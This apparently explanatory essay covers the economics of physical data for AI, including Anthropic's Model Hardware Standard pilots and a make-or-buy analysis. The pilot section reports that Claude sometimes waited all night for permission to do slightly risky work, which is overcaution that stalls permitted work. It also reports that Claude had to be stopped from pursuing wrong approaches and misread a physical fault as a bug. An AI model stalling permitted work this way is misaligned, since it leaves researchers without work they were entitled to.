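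The United States and Britain have begun to build on their public laboratories for AI. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation launched a programme for automated laboratories that researchers can operate remotely. Britain's OpenBind project, based at Diamond Light Source, measures how drug-like molecules attach to proteins, because the Protein Data Bank covers such structures poorly. Public laboratories suit large datasets that many people will use. Researchers usually have to apply for time months ahead, so these laboratories are less suitable for a team that needs a new experiment within days.

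China has applied the idea to robots. Its government helps fund many robot data centres, including one in Shanghai that opened a training ground in January 2025 with room for about 100 humanoids from different makers. The state can buy robots before there are enough customers to pay for them, but it can also end up funding large numbers of robots to record data that nobody wants. Subsidised supply still affects what developers do. In the earlier example, lowering the supplier's price from $60 an hour to $40 would double the break-even point to 2 million hours.

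### A common interface for machines

Laboratory machines from different makers rarely work together without custom software, which can take specialists weeks or months to write. The Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which Anthropic released as a research preview in August 2026, is meant to cut that time to hours or minutes. Anthropic began it with Janelia, a biomedical research campus in Virginia. It works with any AI model, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

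Each device gets a driver, a piece of software that passes commands between a computer and a machine. The basic commands are "read", which might return a temperature, and "write", which might set one. The owner adds notes in ordinary language about things that the code doesn't reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm. From these the driver produces a reference file, which lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. For an incubator, with invented details, the file might include:

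| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Read | Temperature; whether the door is open |
| Write | Target temperature |
| Limit | 20 to 42 °C |
| Owner's note | Takes ten minutes to recover after the door opens |

An agent can warm the incubator to 37 °C by writing 37, but the driver rejects a value of 60, even if the agent has a plausible reason for it. The note should stop the agent from treating a brief drop in temperature as a fault.

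An agent can send commands to a machine one at a time or put them in a program that runs without it. A program helps because AI models are slower than many of the machines they control. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude moved a laser slightly, checked the beam through a camera and repeated this until it learned how the movements affected the beam. It then wrote a program that aligned the laser with a single command.

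The quantum computing company QuEra ran the most thorough pilot, which it describes in *Holding the Light* (2026). Its computers need lasers that stay at an exact frequency. When a large disturbance knocks a laser off that frequency, an expert takes 5 to 10 minutes to restore it, sometimes after driving to the laboratory at night. On a test system with about $700,000 of hardware, Claude proposed ways to restore the laser, tried them and revised them. The result was an ordinary program that runs without an AI model.

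QuEra then disturbed the laser 700 times, in seven different ways. The program restored it 695 times, and even the hardest cases usually took 10 to 14 seconds. In the other five, it correctly reported that it had failed. The laser also slipped 43 times on its own during the pilot, and the program recovered it every time. During development, one of QuEra's laser specialists still had to stop Claude more than once from pursuing something that looked right but wasn't.

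Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested the safety limits more directly by creating six faults, such as a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved, according to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*. Six faults are too few to be reassuring, because a system that missed 30% of faults would still have about a 12% chance of blocking all six. The same team connected its machines in about eight hours and ran drug-dose experiments about three times faster than before.

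Claude did worse when the problem was physical. At Genentech, a protein sample foamed while Claude was operating a machine that moves small amounts of liquid, and Claude mistook the resulting errors for a software bug. It retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more bubbles. Once the researchers explained the cause, it moved to a clean well and mixed less for the rest of the run. noze reports that QuEra also found Claude could not diagnose hardware faults. Claude also sometimes waited all night for permission to do something only slightly risky.

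A common interface could make it easier to rent equipment. Tetsuwan Scientific, another pilot partner, writes instructions such as "spin at 15,000 rpm for five minutes" without naming a machine. Its software finds a suitable centrifuge and converts the instruction into that machine's settings. If contract labs adopted the same standard, a developer could move an experiment from one lab to another without rewriting it. Jonah Cool of Anthropic said the company does not want scientists to be locked in to one vendor (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*).

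But the interface also makes it easier to own instruments. Suppose it reduced the fixed cost of the recording site in the earlier example from $40 million to $30 million. Owning would then be cheaper than using a supplier above 750,000 hours, instead of a million. If suppliers made the same saving and cut their price from $60 to $50 an hour, the break-even point would return to a million hours. So the interface could make physical data cheaper without changing who collects it.

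An interface also can't shorten a queue, ship a frozen sample or detect foam. An experienced technician would have recognised the bubbles immediately, and contract labs may have more such people than an AI company does. MHS has little influence so far. It was not yet public in late August, and it needs a device that software can control. Many laboratories still write custom software, even though an open standard called SiLA 2 has been available since 2018. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* points out that machine makers in Europe will also face new rules on AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027.

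### Why firms make some things and buy others

The break-even calculation assumes that a developer can get the same data whether it owns the equipment or pays a supplier. The economist Oliver Williamson studied how firms should choose when the two options don't give the same result. He argued that firms should buy most things, because suppliers can spread their costs across many customers and have to compete. He thought a firm should own equipment when it is useful mainly to that firm and a contract can't cover what might go wrong.

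Suppose a supplier builds a $10 million rig that fits only one developer's robot hand. The rig will produce 250,000 usable hours of data, so it costs $40 for each hour, and recording costs another $20. The two companies agree on a price of $60 an hour. Once the rig is built, the developer could threaten to leave unless the price falls to $30. The supplier would lose money on the whole project at that price, but it would lose more by refusing, because $30 still covers the cost of recording and nobody else wants the rig.

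The supplier could do the same to the developer. If the developer's new robot can't launch without the data, the supplier could demand $90. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Both companies can foresee it, so they may spend months negotiating guarantees, or the developer may buy the rig instead.

If two companies know what they will need, a long contract can prevent either from demanding better terms once the other depends on it. Their needs are harder to predict when next month's order depends on this month's results. A company that owns the equipment avoids this renegotiation, but its in-house team has no competitor and may keep recording data that are no longer useful.

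Williamson's two conditions lead to different predictions for four kinds of physical data:

| Data | Useful to other buyers? | Easy to specify in a contract? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household video | Yes | Mostly | Buy |
| Demonstrations on one robot | Only if others use the robot | Partly | Own, if the robot is unusual |
| Standard laboratory tests | Yes | Yes | Buy |
| Secret experiments over many rounds | No | No | Own |

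### Household video

According to Memories.ai's account of its customers, most of the top AI labs already buy video of people at work. The cameras are cheap and the same footage can help many robots, so neither labs nor suppliers can easily force the other to accept worse terms. A contract can specify the task, country and camera angle. A supplier named Rajalingam told KQ2 that some customers pay more for footage of American homes, even though wages there can be three times those in India or Vietnam.

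Figure is an exception. It pays people to record everyday tasks through its own platform, Index, and uses the footage to train its Helix models. This only slightly weakens the case for outside suppliers, because a recording platform doesn't need many robots. If a platform cost $5 million a year to run and saved $5 in suppliers' fees per hour of footage, it would pay for itself above a million hours a year. Memories.ai's contributors recorded that much in a month. The largest buyers may therefore set up their own platforms while smaller ones keep buying from suppliers.

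Poor quality could also lead developers to manage the recording themselves, especially if they couldn't tell good footage from bad until they had trained a robot on it. Rajalingam finds only about half of the submitted footage usable. Developers that wanted exclusive footage would also have more reason to manage the recording, since labs that buy the same videos gain no advantage over each other.

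### Demonstrations on one robot

Tesla hires its own people to record data for its humanoid, as the theory predicts. The robot is unusual, its designers keep changing it, and an outside operator would see its weaknesses. OpenAI's laboratory fits the theory less well, because it started with Franka arms, which anyone can buy and many laboratories use. A supplier could have recorded the same data on handling rubber ducks. OpenAI may have wanted to learn how to collect data, or to prepare for its own humanoid.

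XDOF's most specialised service is a stronger counterexample, because it records demonstrations on the robot that a customer wants to train. This can work if the customer owns the robots and XDOF supplies the building and operators. Carmakers do something similar when they own the moulds in their suppliers' factories. If the two companies fall out, the customer can take its robots elsewhere and XDOF can use its building for other customers.

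The amount of data needed could matter more than who owns the robot. If other models need as few demonstrations as Nvidia's GR00T 2, factories will have no reason to hire a supplier or build a data centre. If robots still need thousands of hours of data to reach 99.9% reliability, developers with unusual robots will probably record most of it themselves.

### Standard laboratory tests

Anthropic has its own wet lab but still sent its protein designs to Adaptyv and Twist. It could have bought the machines and chose not to, which is good evidence for the theory. Binding strength is also easy to specify. The usual measure is the concentration at which half of the target molecules have a binder attached, so a lower number means stronger binding. At the assumed price of $200 a test, measuring all 1,320 designs would cost $264,000, which wouldn't keep a laboratory running for long.

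Outside firms also made the results more credible. Adaptyv did not know which Claude model had designed each protein, so it could not favour one.

Even standard tests can fail or give different results from one run to the next. Adaptyv discarded all the results for a sixteenth target, probably because its molecules were sticking to each other. The winning binder from an earlier competition for a target called RBX1 had a measured binding strength of 25.7 nanomolar, according to Adaptyv, but 45 nanomolar when Anthropic had it tested alongside Claude's best design, according to SelectScience. Claude's design was clearly better, at 3.9 nanomolar, but a developer training a model on results from several labs would need the same reference proteins in every batch to make them comparable.

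Turnaround time is the main factor that could change the prediction. Twist Bioscience's *Anthropic designed. Twist delivered* reports that the company made and measured 1,260 designs in under 21 days. That is fast enough for a single study, but an agent that learns from each batch could complete only about 17 rounds a year at that pace. A developer might build its own laboratory if doing so cut each round to a week.

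AI can already do some of the work of contract labs. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract lab's chemical analysis, and Claude reported a purity of 96.4%, compared with the lab's 96.33%. Claude took less than 25 minutes, while the lab's finished report had arrived four days after its first measurement, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Developers may increasingly buy only the physical work and do the analysis themselves. Outside labs would then be faster to use, which would weaken one of the reasons for developers to own a lab.

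### Secret experiments over many rounds

Anthropic's laboratory, where the same team trains Claude and runs the experiments, fits the prediction that developers will own the equipment for this kind of work. A biologist studying what the ART enzymes do can't write a contract for the whole project in advance, because the second experiment depends on the first. Each new order would also reveal something about the discovery. Hiding which model designed a protein, as Anthropic did with Adaptyv, doesn't hide the protein or its target.

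OpenAI's work with Ginkgo shows that a company doesn't need to own a lab just because its project takes several rounds of experiments. All six rounds used the same kind of test and had the same goal, so the two companies could agree on the method at the start. They also published the results. Companies rarely disclose secret projects, so outsiders don't know how many of those projects contract labs already handle.

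Contract labs could make ownership less important here too if they rented out machines by the hour and let the customer's agent control them through something like MHS. The lab's staff would load plates with coded labels and deal with foam and jams, without knowing the purpose of the experiment. The customer could change the method after every round without a new contract. The staff might still work out what was in the samples, and they would need to know if the work involved dangerous microbes. If developers began to run their most valuable experiments this way, secrecy and changing plans would no longer be good reasons to own a laboratory, and whether to own one would depend mainly on how many hours they needed the machines.
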